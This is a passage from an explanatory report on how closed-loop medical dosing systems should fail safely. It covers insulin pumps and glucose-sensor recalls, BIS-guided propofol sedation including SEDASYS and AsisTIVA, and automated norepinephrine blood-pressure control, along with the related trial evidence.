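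Another Mobi fault involved a part even less related to insulin delivery, the vibration motor used for alerts. The pump's software monitors the current through this motor. According to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, some software versions wrongly detected a motor failure and triggered "Malfunction 12". The pump then stopped insulin and disconnected from both the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths by 4 November 2025.

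When the Mobi's alert breaks, a better safe state than stopping insulin would be to continue the basal rate, sound an alarm and ask the user to get a replacement pump. The fault is arguably serious, since the user may miss the next real warning. But the Mobi also makes sounds, and losing insulin is a certain hazard, while missing a future alert is only a possible one. The stop also takes away the glucose readings when the user most needs them, and the user has to switch to a backup such as a pen or syringe. FDA advises owners of Tandem's t:slim X2 to do the same if they see "Malfunction 16".

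Ordinary exits are less dangerous but can still wear users down. On the 670G, every sensor change puts the pump in Safe Basal for up to 90 minutes, and an alert for required meter readings is on by default. If a system had one real sensor fault every 200 days and one needless exit a week, its user would get about 29 needless exits for each useful one. Many people would start to dismiss the messages, and some would stop using automatic mode and lose its benefits.

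Designers can make exits rarer by lengthening the time limits, dropping some of the triggers or asking for fewer meter readings, but each change has a drawback. If the 670G allowed six hours at maximum delivery instead of four, it would interrupt fewer people after a large meal, but a patient whose insulin was leaking away would wait two more hours for the pump to react. Fewer meter readings make the system easier to live with but remove one of the few checks that do not depend on the sensor. It is better to improve the sensor first, then relax the checks as far as its measured error rate allows.

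### Leaks that the controller compensates for

Insulet's Omnipod 5 is a small pump, called a Pod, that sticks to the skin and delivers insulin through a soft tube. In March 2026, Insulet recalled Pods with a tear in this tube that let insulin leak inside the device. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) lists 1,240,115 units and notes that not every defective Pod raises an alarm.

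Two warnings can appear, though neither detects the leak directly. If enough insulin reaches the circuitry to cause a short, the Pod sounds a Hazard Alarm, stops all delivery and tells the user to replace it. If glucose stays high until the system reaches its maximum automatic delivery, an Automated Delivery Restriction alert tells the user to check their glucose and act. This alert works on the same principle as the 670G's four-hour limit.

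A closed loop can completely mask a smaller leak. For example, a patient may need 1 unit per hour from a Pod that loses 40% of what it pumps, with a controller that can command up to 3 units per hour. The controller raises its command to about 1.7 units, the patient receives 1, and glucose returns to normal without an alert. If the Pod loses 80%, the command would have to reach 5 units. Because the controller can command only 3, the patient receives 0.6, and glucose rises until the alert appears.

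The hidden leak makes the dosing history wrong. The system recorded 1.7 units per hour for a patient who received 1. If it used that history to set the fallback rate after a Pod change, the new Pod would deliver 70% too much insulin. The updated profile in the patent would have this weakness unless the pump discarded data from suspect equipment.

In May 2026 Insulet announced a separate correction for about 7 million Pods over a tear just above the skin. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports 24 serious adverse events associated with high glucose and no deaths. More than half of the Pods had already been used or had expired.

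Medtronic's MiniMed 600 and 700 series pumps can deliver too much insulin when the pump is above the infusion site and too little when it is below, according to *FDA recall Z-1751-2026*, AI Analytics' copy of an FDA record. In automatic mode, the sensor offers some protection because the controller can respond to the resulting change in glucose. Manual Mode lacks this protection, so switching to it because of a bad sensor also leaves the patient more exposed to delivery errors.

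### Readings that are wrong but plausible

A missing reading is easier to handle, provided the software treats it as missing. Version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software, used with Control-IQ+, failed to do so when glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap in sensor data. It calculated a false trend across the gap and could give too much or too little insulin. The FDA record lists 85 affected Mobi pumps. It gives no reason for the 255 threshold, but a storage error is a reasonable guess because 255 is the largest value one byte can hold, as in the counter behind the second Yakima accident.

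Tandem told affected users to turn off Control-IQ+ and continue on their programmed profile. That was a suitable safe state because the fault was in the automatic adjustment and the pump itself still worked. The pump could not have switched to this state automatically, because nothing in the software indicated that its calculated trend was wrong.

On 24 November 2025, Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. Abbott (2025) traced the problem to one production line and about 3 million sensors in the United States, roughly half of which had expired or been used. The company had received 736 reports of severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, all outside the United States.

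By 7 January 2026, reported serious injuries had risen to 860, with deaths still at seven, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The reported events were associated with the sensors, but the reports do not establish that a sensor caused each one. The American figures give about 38 reported events per million sensors used or expired. The rate per defective sensor must be higher, because only some sensors from the line were faulty, and people do not report every injury.

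FDA mainly describes harm from people's own decisions, such as eating extra carbohydrate or skipping or delaying insulin after a falsely low reading. Libre 3 sensors can also send readings to connected devices, and FDA refers people with a connected pump to the pump's manual for help finding the sensor's serial number. But FDA does not report how many of the injuries involved a pump that was dosing automatically, so these totals can't be used to estimate the harm from closed loops.

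If a sensor reads 40% too low and a closed-loop controller aims for 110 mg/dL, the controller will probably hold the reading near 110 while true glucose settles at about 183. The reading would look normal, and delivery might be only a little below normal, so a limit on hours at minimum delivery would not trigger. A sensor stuck at 60 would be easier to catch, because the controller would keep insulin at the minimum until it reached the time limit.

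A finger-prick test can reveal the steady error. Under the 670G's rule, a meter reading of 183 against a sensor reading of 110 is a difference of about 66%, well above the 35% threshold. However, because Medtronic measures the difference as a percentage of the sensor's value, a sensor has to read about 26% too low before the check responds. A sensor that reads too high can show 100 when true glucose is 66, which is already low, without reaching the threshold. The check also works only when the user takes a meter reading.

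Falsely high readings leave less margin for safety. If a sensor reads 40% too high, the same controller keeps actual glucose near 79 mg/dL. If it reads double, actual glucose settles at 55, and the patient may have a seizure if it falls further. In September 2024, FDA announced a recall of other Libre 3 sensors for falsely high readings, with two reported injuries, according to ACP. Falsely low readings have caused far more injuries, but that doesn't mean they are more dangerous for each person exposed.

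Individual cases suggest how large the errors may be, but the evidence is weak. McCune Law Group (2026), which represents the plaintiff in a lawsuit against Abbott, alleges that a Libre 3 Plus showed 68 mg/dL when a California man's true glucose was 551. He died on 17 November 2025. An automatic pump receiving a reading of 68 would probably reduce or stop insulin, the opposite of what a person at 551 needs. The allegation concerns what the sensor displayed, and no court has tested it yet.

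*Three More Deaths Reported After Dexcom G7 Faults*, from the investor-linked news outlet Hunterbrook, describes a woman who used another manufacturer's sensor, the Dexcom G7, with an automated insulin pump. On the day of the fatal event, the sensor showed notably low glucose although she had signs of ketoacidosis, and she received more glucose after an ambulance arrived. The account comes from FDA's database of adverse events, where a report does not establish the cause of a death. If the reading was wrong, the pump and the people trying to help her may both have acted on it.

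Abbott advises people to use a blood glucose meter when sensor readings do not match their symptoms. This is sound advice for someone who is awake and feels unwell, but many people with high glucose have no clear symptoms for hours. A meter reading at a fixed time each day would catch some sensor errors that symptoms don't reveal. When a patient is vomiting or breathing heavily, a ketone test can reveal a lack of insulin even if the sensor shows a normal or low glucose value.

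## Closed-loop anaesthesia and sedation

Propofol is an intravenous drug that sedates patients or keeps them unconscious during surgery. It starts and stops working quickly, so a dosing error can cause harm within minutes. Several closed-loop systems use a measurement of brain activity to adjust the dose. If that measurement fails, the right safe state depends mainly on whether a ventilator is breathing for the patient.

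### From brain activity to a dose

A sensor on the forehead records the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor converts the recording into a number called the bispectral index (BIS). The index is 100 in a fully awake person and 0 when the recording is flat. Controllers for surgery and intensive care usually target a BIS between 40 and 60.

No sensor in these systems measures propofol in the brain. The controller estimates its concentration there from the doses already given and a standard model of how the drug spreads through the body. Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, relate the estimate to the index with an S-shaped curve:

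BIS = 100 − 100 × C^γ / (C^γ + C₅₀^γ)

C is the estimated concentration, C₅₀ is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, and γ is the steepness of the curve. For an average patient, C₅₀ is 2.5 µg/ml and γ is 3.01. The formula then gives an index of 60 at about 2.2 µg/ml, 50 at 2.5 and 40 at 2.9, so a change of 0.7 µg/ml covers the target range. The response can vary as much as threefold, so a fixed concentration suits few patients and feedback is useful.

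### Two hazards and the patient's airway

Too little propofol can leave a patient conscious during an operation, which anaesthetists call awareness. Too much lowers blood pressure and delays waking, according to *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*. It can also stop the patient's breathing. *High Incidence of Burst Suppression during Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Colonoscopy* cites a review of legal claims in which sedation that depressed breathing accounted for over half of the claims from gastrointestinal suites. Propofol was involved in 78% of those. Such claims are evidence of how patients come to harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

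When the controller loses its brain signal, it cannot tell which hazard is closer. The consequences of a wrong guess depend on the airway:

| | Ventilated patient | Patient breathing unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol continues and is too high | Blood pressure falls | Breathing may stop |
| Propofol stops | The patient may wake during surgery or with a tube in the throat | The patient wakes, and the procedure may have to pause |

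Continuing at the last level is usually better when the patient is ventilated, because the ventilator removes the most urgent danger of an overdose. If the patient is breathing unaided, stopping is safer, because an unnecessary dose can kill, while an unnecessary stop causes some discomfort.

A ventilator does not protect the circulation, though, so a patient whose blood pressure is already unstable may tolerate a held dose badly.

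### Holding the last concentration in intensive care

Neckebroek and colleagues tested this kind of hold at Ghent University Hospital in 2008 and 2009, in 36 patients on ventilators after coronary bypass surgery. Staff set the propofol concentration by hand for one group, and two different controllers set it for the others. The groups consisted of consecutive patients, without random assignment.

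One controller used the average patient's curve to predict the index over the next ten time steps and chose the dose that would bring the index closest to the target. The other, a Bayesian controller, started from the same curve and kept refitting it to the individual patient's responses.

The monitor also rates the quality of its signal. When the rating fell below 50%, the system opened the loop, held propofol at the most recent estimated concentration and alerted the nurse. It resumed automatic control once accurate readings returned. Neckebroek and colleagues give no time limit for the hold.

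To hold the estimated concentration of propofol steady, the pump has to slow down over time. At a constant rate, the drug would build up as the body's tissues fill with it, and the patient would slowly become more deeply sedated. But the estimate assumes that the drug reaches the patient. If the infusion line leaks while the loop is open, the estimated concentration still looks correct, and only the nurse can notice that the patient is waking.

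The last concentration may also be a poor one to hold, because noise can distort the index before the quality rating drops below 50%, and the controller may already have responded to the distorted values. Holding the average concentration from the preceding ten minutes would reduce this risk, unless the patient's needs had changed in that time.

| | Predictive controller | Bayesian controller | Staff |
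|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean time under closed-loop control | 93% | 99% | – |
| Median time with BIS 40–60 | 68% | 75% | 68% |
| Median time with BIS below 40 | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Median time with BIS above 60 | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Median estimated propofol (µg/ml) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Sessions lasted about six hours, so the predictive controller was out of closed-loop control for an average of 24 minutes per session and the Bayesian one for about four. The study does not show whether this time came in one long gap or many short ones, which greatly affects how safe a hold is. Nurses could also take over in an emergency, which counted as a system failure, but the results do not include the number of takeovers.

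Both controllers used less propofol than the staff and kept the index closer to its target. The second result is partly due to the scoring, which measured the staff's error from exactly 50 even though their acceptable range was 40 to 60. Time within that range did not differ significantly between the groups. Patients under the predictive controller also received more of the opioid remifentanil later in the session, which may have made the index easier to control.

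The system also capped the estimated propofol concentration at 15 µg/ml, about eight times the median the controllers used. On the average curve, that concentration gives an index below 1, which means almost no measurable brain activity. Like the highest insulin limits in AndroidAPS, the cap could stop only a wildly wrong command. A cap based on what the same patient had needed over the previous hour would protect the patient much better, provided staff could raise it when needed.

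### Clean signals that mislead

A signal-quality rating detects noise, but a clean recording can still give the wrong index. Forehead muscles produce electrical activity that overlaps with the fast brain activity typical of wakefulness. If the monitor counts muscle activity as brain activity, the index rises and the controller gives more propofol. Ketamine, another anaesthetic, can also raise the index while making the patient less conscious.

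Suppose such an effect adds 15 points to the index and the controller's target is 50. The controller will hold the true value at 35, which on the average curve takes about 3.1 µg/ml of propofol instead of 2.5. If the effect adds 30 points, the concentration rises to about 4.0 µg/ml, almost 60% more than the patient needs. The display shows 50 throughout, so neither the quality rating nor an alarm on the index responds.

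An index that reads too low puts the patient at risk of awareness. If another drug lowers the index by 15 points without deepening unconsciousness, a controller with a target of 50 cuts propofol until the true value is 65.

This problem came up when the Japanese company Nihon Kohden applied to market a system that controls propofol, remifentanil and the muscle relaxant rocuronium. According to the *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022) from PMDA, Japan's regulator of drugs and medical devices, PMDA asked what would happen if doctors added other drugs. The company answered that if another painkiller lowered the index, the controller would reduce propofol, so feedback would prevent both overdose and underdose. That reasoning works only if the index still measures unconsciousness correctly. PMDA accepted that the immediate risk was low but found no clinical evidence for such combinations,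 so it told the company to warn doctors and advise careful monitoring.

Muscle relaxants remove most of the muscle activity that can distort the index, but a paralysed patient can't move to show that they are awake. Their heart rate and blood pressure may still rise, although opioids and heart drugs can blunt both responses. An anaesthetist who knows which drugs the patient has received can allow for these effects, but a controller that reads only the index cannot. A controller could usefully sound an alarm when the propofol requirement changes sharply without an obvious reason, much as some insulin pumps do after hours at maximum delivery.

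### How SEDASYS stopped the drug

SEDASYS, made by Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon business, sedated adults who were breathing for themselves during colonoscopy or examination of the upper digestive tract. It did not use a brain-activity index. The doctor entered a dose rate, and the machine limited or interrupted it according to the patient's breathing, oxygen saturation and responsiveness. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes two levels of alarm:

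| Alarm | Trigger | Propofol | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Falling oxygen saturation (92%) or slow breathing | Suspended | Automatic, at a lower rate, once the condition clears |
| Red | Low oxygen saturation or no breathing | Stopped | By the clinician, after the alarm clears |

Other red alarms, such as one for low blood pressure, did not stop the drug. The FDA explains that a reflex, rather than the propofol, may have caused the drop in pressure, so the doctor had to assess the patient first.

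The machine tested responsiveness by using sound and vibration to prompt the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient did not respond, the machine limited increases in the dose but did not stop the drug, so a dropped handset could not interrupt delivery. However, a patient too deeply sedated to respond could keep receiving the drug at the existing rate until their breathing or oxygen saturation deteriorated.

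SEDASYS also gave oxygen, starting at 2 litres per minute and increasing to 8 when saturation fell below 96% and to 12 when it fell to 88% or less. Extra oxygen protects the patient but can prevent an oximeter from detecting failing breathing, as with the opioid pumps. SEDASYS had a separate sensor for exhaled carbon dioxide, which could detect that breathing had stopped while saturation was still normal.

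Clinicians could override the safe state. A button gave an extra 0.25 mg/kg of propofol, as much as the machine delivered in just over three minutes at the highest permitted starting rate. The only limit was a 90-second wait between extra doses. During an alarm for low oxygen or stopped breathing, the machine displayed a warning but still allowed the dose. Clinicians used the button in 77% of the colonoscopies in the main trial. Blocking the button during those two alarms would have been safer, since a patient who is not breathing rarely needs more propofol.

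### The SEDASYS trial and FDA's staffing rules

The trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight American sites in 2007 to SEDASYS or to the usual combination of a sedative, midazolam, and an opioid. Among colonoscopy patients, the main results were:

| | SEDASYS | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation below 90% for over 15 seconds | 5% of patients | 15% |
| Lowest saturation | 72% | 39% |
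| Breathing stopped for over 30 seconds | 35% of patients | 33% |
| Longest pause in breathing | 124 seconds | 175 seconds |
| Mean recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

The main outcome combined the frequency, depth and duration of low oxygen saturation. It averaged 17.8 with SEDASYS and 98.8 with usual sedation, a significant difference. For upper digestive examinations, the averages were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that chance could explain. No patient in the SEDASYS group had a serious adverse event.

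Pauses in breathing were about equally common in both groups, so SEDASYS mainly limited their consequences. The machine's oxygen increases may have contributed as much as its interruptions of propofol. The trial can't establish how much either safeguard achieved, because it didn't test them separately and the groups also received different drugs.

Sedation went deeper than intended in 12 of 496 SEDASYS patients and 5 of 504 other patients. Some patients did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. This worried FDA because the propofol label restricted the drug to people trained in general anaesthesia, and the nurses in the trial did not have that training. An advisory panel had voted 8 to 2 for approval in May 2009, but the agency refused to approve the device. Ethicon petitioned for a review and later withdrew the petition, according to FDA (2011).

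The FDA approved SEDASYS in May 2013 with two staffing rules. One trained member of the team had to manage the sedation and take no part in the procedure, and an anaesthesia professional had to be available on site to respond to an emergency. The rules were needed because stopping propofol does not open a blocked airway or restore breathing at once. Someone may have to lift the patient's chin or use a mask and bag within a minute or two.

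FDA also required a study of how staff responded to alarms in 866 patients. A single confirmed failure to respond would keep the rule about the anaesthesia professional in place. A second study, of 7,430 patients, was to count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient. The two studies would have measured the human response that the safe state depended on. The original trial had not been designed to measure it.

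### Why SEDASYS was withdrawn

SEDASYS went on sale in October 2014 and failed in March 2016 for lack of market demand, according to *Case study* from NCSES, the US statistical agency for science and engineering. It points to opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the small number of procedures the machine could serve. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) also attributes the failure to poor sales and resistance from doctors and nurses. The staffing rules probably made the machine harder to sell, because hospitals would buy it largely to save anaesthetists' time.

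Ethicon said it was prioritising other investments and denied that safety played a part, Gapinski (2016) reports. The machine did have safety problems. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a journalists' copy of FDA records, lists a May 2015 recall in the most serious class. In February 2016, a month before the withdrawal, FDA approved software changes to how SEDASYS handled disturbed oximeter readings and how it warned about poor signal quality, according to *P080009 S011*. Neither record shows that safety caused the withdrawal, but the software change suggests that distinguishing a bad reading from a patient in trouble was still difficult in practice.

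### Closed-loop anaesthesia since SEDASYS

Randomised trials in surgery have generally found that automatic control keeps the index in range at least as well as manual control, though the gain can be modest. In *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, a multicentre trial, patients' index was between 40 and 60 for 84% of the time with automatic control and 80% with manual adjustment.

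Nihon Kohden's three-drug system did better than manual control on its trial's own measure, the share of the operation during which sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate. The trial enrolled 123 patients at five Japanese sites, and the average was 87% with the system and 65% with manual control. *Safety and efficacy of an automated anesthesia delivery system* (Huang, 2023) appears to summarise the same trial, so it should not count as separate evidence.

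Most of the advantage came from muscle relaxation, which was on target 91% of the time with the system and 72% without it. The target was exactly one twitch in response to four electrical pulses, and an anaesthetist may see little reason to correct a small deviation. Sedation was on target 96% of the time with the system and 90% without it. When signal quality fell below 80%, the trial used the anaesthetist's judgement of sedation, so these results don't depend entirely on the index.

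The system relies on an anaesthetist to take over. It displays a message if it loses contact with the patient monitor or the pumps, or if its software fails, and the anaesthetist switches to manual control if the problem persists. The pumps and monitors still show the necessary information if the controller becomes unusable. PMDA reports no malfunctions in the trial but does not say how often anaesthetists overrode the system. The absence of malfunctions is weak evidence about handover, because anaesthetists may also have intervened when the equipment was working but the dose seemed wrong.

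One error in the trial would have been hard for any controller to detect. Before a patient was intubated, someone had set up the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in reverse order, so a command for more painkiller would deliver more muscle relaxant. Both pumps could still report that they were working correctly. Staff therefore have to catch such errors earlier, for example by scanning each syringe when they connect it.

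Japan's advisory committee recommended approval in August 2022, with compulsory training and without the word "robotic" in the product's name. PMDA had worried that the word implied a replacement for anaesthetists. The approved use excludes the most seriously ill patients, heart and blood-vessel surgery, therapeutic cooling and pregnancy. Only two patients in the group treated with the system had severe general illness, so PMDA also required a follow-up survey of 150 patients, half of them in that category. A survey of that size is enough to find common problems but will probably miss rare ones.

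The product, now called AsisTIVA, went on sale in July 2023, according to AMED, the Japanese agency that funded its development. Minote, Kakuta and Tanaka (2025) report no adverse effects in its first use at Tokushima University and name three universities certified to use it. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* describes a trial of 79 patients in which AsisTIVA ran the anaesthesia while researchers compared automatic and manual control of fluids. The trial shows that hospitals can combine two automated systems, but it did not compare AsisTIVA with an anaesthetist.

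Automating one drug does not ensure that another stays on target. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a randomised trial during burn surgery, a computer adjusted the opioid remifentanil using a measure of the body's response to pain. The brain-activity index was on target only 37% of the time in the automatic group and 43% in the standard group. In both groups it was below 40 more than half the time, so patients were more deeply anaesthetised than intended, even though the total propofol dose was relatively low.

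## Blood-pressure drugs that cannot simply be stopped

Vasopressors raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Patients may need them during major surgery or in shock, when the pressure is too low to supply the heart, brain and kidneys. The most common one, norepinephrine, leaves the body so quickly that a pump has to deliver it continuously. Several research systems adjust the pump's rate automatically using readings from a blood-pressure sensor. If the sensor fails, stopping the pump prevents an overdose, but the patient's pressure can collapse before anyone reaches the bed.

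### How fast pressure falls after a stop

Doctors usually set the dose by the mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat. Guidelines for shock generally recommend at least 65 mmHg. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, give norepinephrine a half-life of about 2.4 minutes. Take an invented patient whose mean pressure is 70 mmHg with the drug and would be 45 without it. If the effect fades in step with the amount of drug left, then t minutes after the pump stops

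pressure = 45 + 25 × 2^(−t/2.4)

| Time since the stop | Norepinephrine left | Mean pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70 |
| 46 seconds | 80% | 65 |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 59 |
| 5 minutes | 24% | 51 |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 46 |

Nobody knows exactly how long a patient can tolerate such low pressures. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* (Baykuziyev, Khan and colleagues, 2023) cites research linking even one minute below a threshold of 55 to 65 mmHg during surgery to worse outcomes. Part of that link may be due to sicker patients having lower pressures. Still, harm clearly develops within minutes, compared with hours after an insulin pump stops.

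Restarting a stopped norepinephrine pump does not raise blood pressure at once. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change in the norepinephrine rate takes 3 to 5 minutes to affect the pressure. An expiring permission makes an opioid pump safer, but it would therefore be dangerous here if the pump stopped when the permission lapsed. Too much norepinephrine is also harmful, because high pressure strains the heart and can worsen bleeding.

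### Three kinds of pressure sensor

The sensor determines how quickly a controller can respond and how it is likely to fail. Felippe and colleagues compare the three main types:

| Sensor | New readings | Common causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Arm cuff | Every 1–5 minutes | Movement, a badly placed cuff, failed inflation |
| Finger cuff | Almost continuous, with pauses to recalibrate | Movement, narrowed blood vessels, poor circulation |
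| Catheter in an artery | Every heartbeat | Air bubbles, kinks, a pressure gauge at the wrong height |

They put the total delay, from detecting a pressure change to the drug taking effect, at 2 to 4 minutes with an arm cuff and 10 to 30 seconds with an arterial catheter. The catheter range is hard to reconcile with the 3 to 5 minutes they give for norepinephrine to act. It probably covers the electronics and the pump but not the patient's full response. A controller that changes the rate every 12 seconds makes 15 to 25 changes before the first takes full effect, so it needs limits on how fast it can raise the dose.

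In an early study during caesarean sections, monitoring failures interrupted the controller in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the cuff. The controller gave phenylephrine, another vasopressor, at a fixed rate whenever the systolic pressure, the peak pressure during each heartbeat, was below the patient's baseline, and stopped when it was above. This rule kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of the baseline.

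Finger cuffs lose accuracy when the blood vessels in the finger narrow, which vasopressors cause, so the readings can be least reliable when the dose is highest. A more elaborate controller does not solve this. Felippe and colleagues describe an obstetric system whose designers added a rule to give the drug faster when pressure was falling. The typical deviation from target rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, probably because the new rule reacted to noise.

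### What to do when the pressure signal disappears

No single response is safe against every hazard:

| Response | Hazard it controls | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the drug | High pressure from an excessive dose | Pressure collapses within minutes |
| Hold the last rate | Sudden loss of the drug | A wrong rate continues, or the patient's need changes |
| Move to a fixed rate within set limits | Loss of the drug, and an extreme last rate | The rate may not suit the patient, and the change itself can disturb the pressure |
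| Switch to an arm cuff | Dosing without any measurement | Pressure can fall between readings, and the cuff can fail too |
| Hand over to a person | Faults the device cannot interpret | The patient depends on how soon someone arrives |

A system that hands over to a nurse still has to control the pump until the nurse arrives, and an arm cuff needs time to take a reading. A sensible fallback mode would combine a handover with other responses. The device could freeze the rate, sound an alarm and start a cuff measurement immediately. If the cuff confirmed the last reliable pressure, the device could keep that rate and make only small changes between further cuff readings. If two cuff measurements failed, it could move gradually to a fixed rate based on what the patient had needed over the past hour.

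The cuff is a fairly independent check on an arterial catheter, because an air bubble in the catheter's tubing does not affect it. But it is a poor backup for a finger cuff on a shivering patient, because shivering can disturb both. Felippe and colleagues recommend setting in advance how far two sensors may disagree before someone reviews the readings. Otherwise, the controller could switch between the two readings and change the dose each time.

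### Holding the dose or holding the reading

Holding the last dose freezes the pump. Holding the last reading means that the controller keeps calculating as if the pressure had not changed. Most norepinephrine controllers use a method called PID control, for which Sriram and colleagues give the formula

output = K_p × e + K_i × (sum of e over time) + K_d × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the error, the target pressure minus the measured pressure, and the three constants set how strongly the controller responds to its size, duration and trend. The middle term sums the error over time, which lets the controller keep raising the dose for a patient who responds weakly. If the target is 70 mmHg and the last reading before the signal disappears is 62, e stays at 8 and the sum keeps growing. If this term adds 0.1 µg/min to the rate each minute for every mmHg of error, that one old reading would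 raise a rate of 6 µg/min to 14 in ten minutes. The device must stop the sum from growing while the signal is missing.

Felippe and colleagues accept holding the last value for very short gaps but call it hazardous for longer ones, without giving a limit in minutes. Holding the dose is safer than holding the reading, but it also has to be brief. If a patient's pressure drifts down by 1 mmHg a minute while the infusion rate stays fixed, it falls from 70 to 55 mmHg in 15 minutes. If bleeding lowers it by 5 mmHg a minute, the same fall takes three minutes. Since the device cannot distinguish between these cases, the hold should last little longer than one or two cuff measurements. The propofol hold at Ghent could reasonably last longer because the patients' needs were changing more slowly.

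### An arterial line that reads low

A device can recognise a missing signal as a fault, but a clot or air bubble in the arterial line can instead damp the pressure wave, flattening its peak so that the systolic reading is too low. A norepinephrine controller would respond by raising the dose. Baykuziyev and colleagues describe the opposite response in an early system that controlled blood pressure with the anaesthetic gas halothane. Because halothane lowers blood pressure, a falsely low reading from a blocked line would make that controller cut the anaesthetic.

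Most systems aim for a mean pressure, but *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion* tested one that aimed for a systolic pressure of 130 mmHg. In 12 surgical patients, with no comparison group, the system kept the pressure within 10% of that target for a median of 92.4% of the time. A hypothetical patient under such a controller might be at 130 mmHg on 6 µg/min, with each further 1 µg/min assumed to raise systolic pressure by 5 mmHg.

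1. The line becomes damped and shows 80% of the true pressure. The display falls to 104.
2. The controller raises the dose until the display is back at 130. The true pressure is now about 163 and the rate is 12.5 µg/min.
3. The damping worsens and the line shows only 60% of the true pressure. To bring the display back to 130, the controller raises the true pressure to about 217, at a rate of 23 µg/min.
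4. The signal finally becomes so poor that the device rejects it and holds the last rate, which is almost four times what the patient needed at the start.

After such a fault, the controller should not hold the last rate. A fixed rate based on the past hour would be much closer to 6 µg/min if the damping had developed quickly, but it would be too low for a patient whose need had actually risen. A limit of twice the hourly average, or 12 µg/min, would have kept the true pressure at about 160. A cuff measurement would have revealed the error earlier, because the gap was already 26 mmHg in step 1.

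Checks on the shape of the wave can detect damping in an arterial line, and Felippe and colleagues consider most arterial-line faults detectable this way. A pressure gauge at the wrong height is harder to detect because it shifts the whole wave without changing its shape. Each 10 cm of height error changes the reading by about 7 mmHg. If staff raise the bed by 20 cm and leave the gauge on its pole, the gauge reads about 15 mmHg too high, and a controller with a target mean of 70 mmHg lets the true mean fall to about 55.

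Errors in measuring arterial pressure also happen with manual dosing. Sriram and colleagues cite a voluntary database of 10,518 adverse events in anaesthesia, of which 27 involved arterial pressure equipment. A gauge at the wrong height caused six of the 27, including one in which low pressure went unrecognised and several organs failed. Voluntary reports can't establish how common the error is, because unnoticed errors aren't reported. A clinician who doses manually may notice that the patient's condition doesn't match the reading. A closed loop removes one of the occasions for checking the patient.

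### Failures between the controller and the pump

Felippe and colleagues sort failures into those of the sensor, the algorithm and the connections between devices. Two of the studies they reviewed documented communication failures with the pump. Third-party drivers and mismatched protocols can delay a new dose setting or keep it from reaching the pump. The controller may then calculate the next dose as if the rate had gone up, while the pump is still running at the old one. If the pressure stays low, the controller raises the setting again, and the patient can receive a large increase when the connection returns.

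The remedies are for the pump to confirm each command and for both devices to exchange regular signals that they are still connected. The pump also needs its own default therapy. An expiring command can work for norepinephrine if the pump then switches to a stored rate, as insulin pumps do. Unlike a basal schedule, that rate can become outdated within the hour, so the controller would have to update it often while the readings are reliable.

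### Randomised trials

Three trials tested a norepinephrine controller against manual adjustment and measured how long patients had low blood pressure. *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* (Joosten, Chirnoaga and colleagues, 2021) covered patients during abdominal surgery. *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion* (Desebbe, Rinehart and Van der Linden, 2022) covered the first two hours or so of intensive care after heart surgery, and *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues, 2024) covered the same period after major abdominal surgery.

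| Trial | Patients | Definition of low mean pressure | Closed loop, median time low | Manual, median time low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joosten and colleagues | 30 | Below 90% of baseline | 1.6% | 15.4% |
| Desebbe and colleagues | 37 | Below 65 mmHg | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Coeckelenbergh and colleagues | 53 | Below 80 mmHg | 1% | 26% |

The differences are large and consistent. The last difference probably overstates the benefit, because the target of 80 to 90 mmHg was unusually high and nurses may have been used to aiming lower. The median time below 65 mmHg was zero in both groups, although some manually treated patients did spend time below that level.

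The controller's main advantage is that it can adjust the infusion rate very often. In the heart-surgery trial, it changed the rate a median of 581 times in two hours, compared with 13 times for the nurses, and gave about the same total dose. No clinician could confirm each of those changes, so a controller that requires approval has to make larger, less frequent ones.

*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined these trials with three others, totalling 215 patients. The three others covered 38 surgical patients whose system also managed fluids, 18 patients with severe brain injury, and 39 patients with septic shock whom a controller weaned off norepinephrine. Across the five trials with comparable data, closed-loop control increased time on target by 34 percentage points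 and reduced time with low pressure by 18 points. It did not significantly change major adverse events, and the trials that reported length of stay in intensive care found no difference.

Their search ran to June 2025 and found no eligible trials later than 2024. They also cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Chiou and colleagues of eight trials and 640 patients, which likewise found better blood-pressure control. Many of those patients were women having caesarean sections, so the analysis is weaker evidence for patients in shock.

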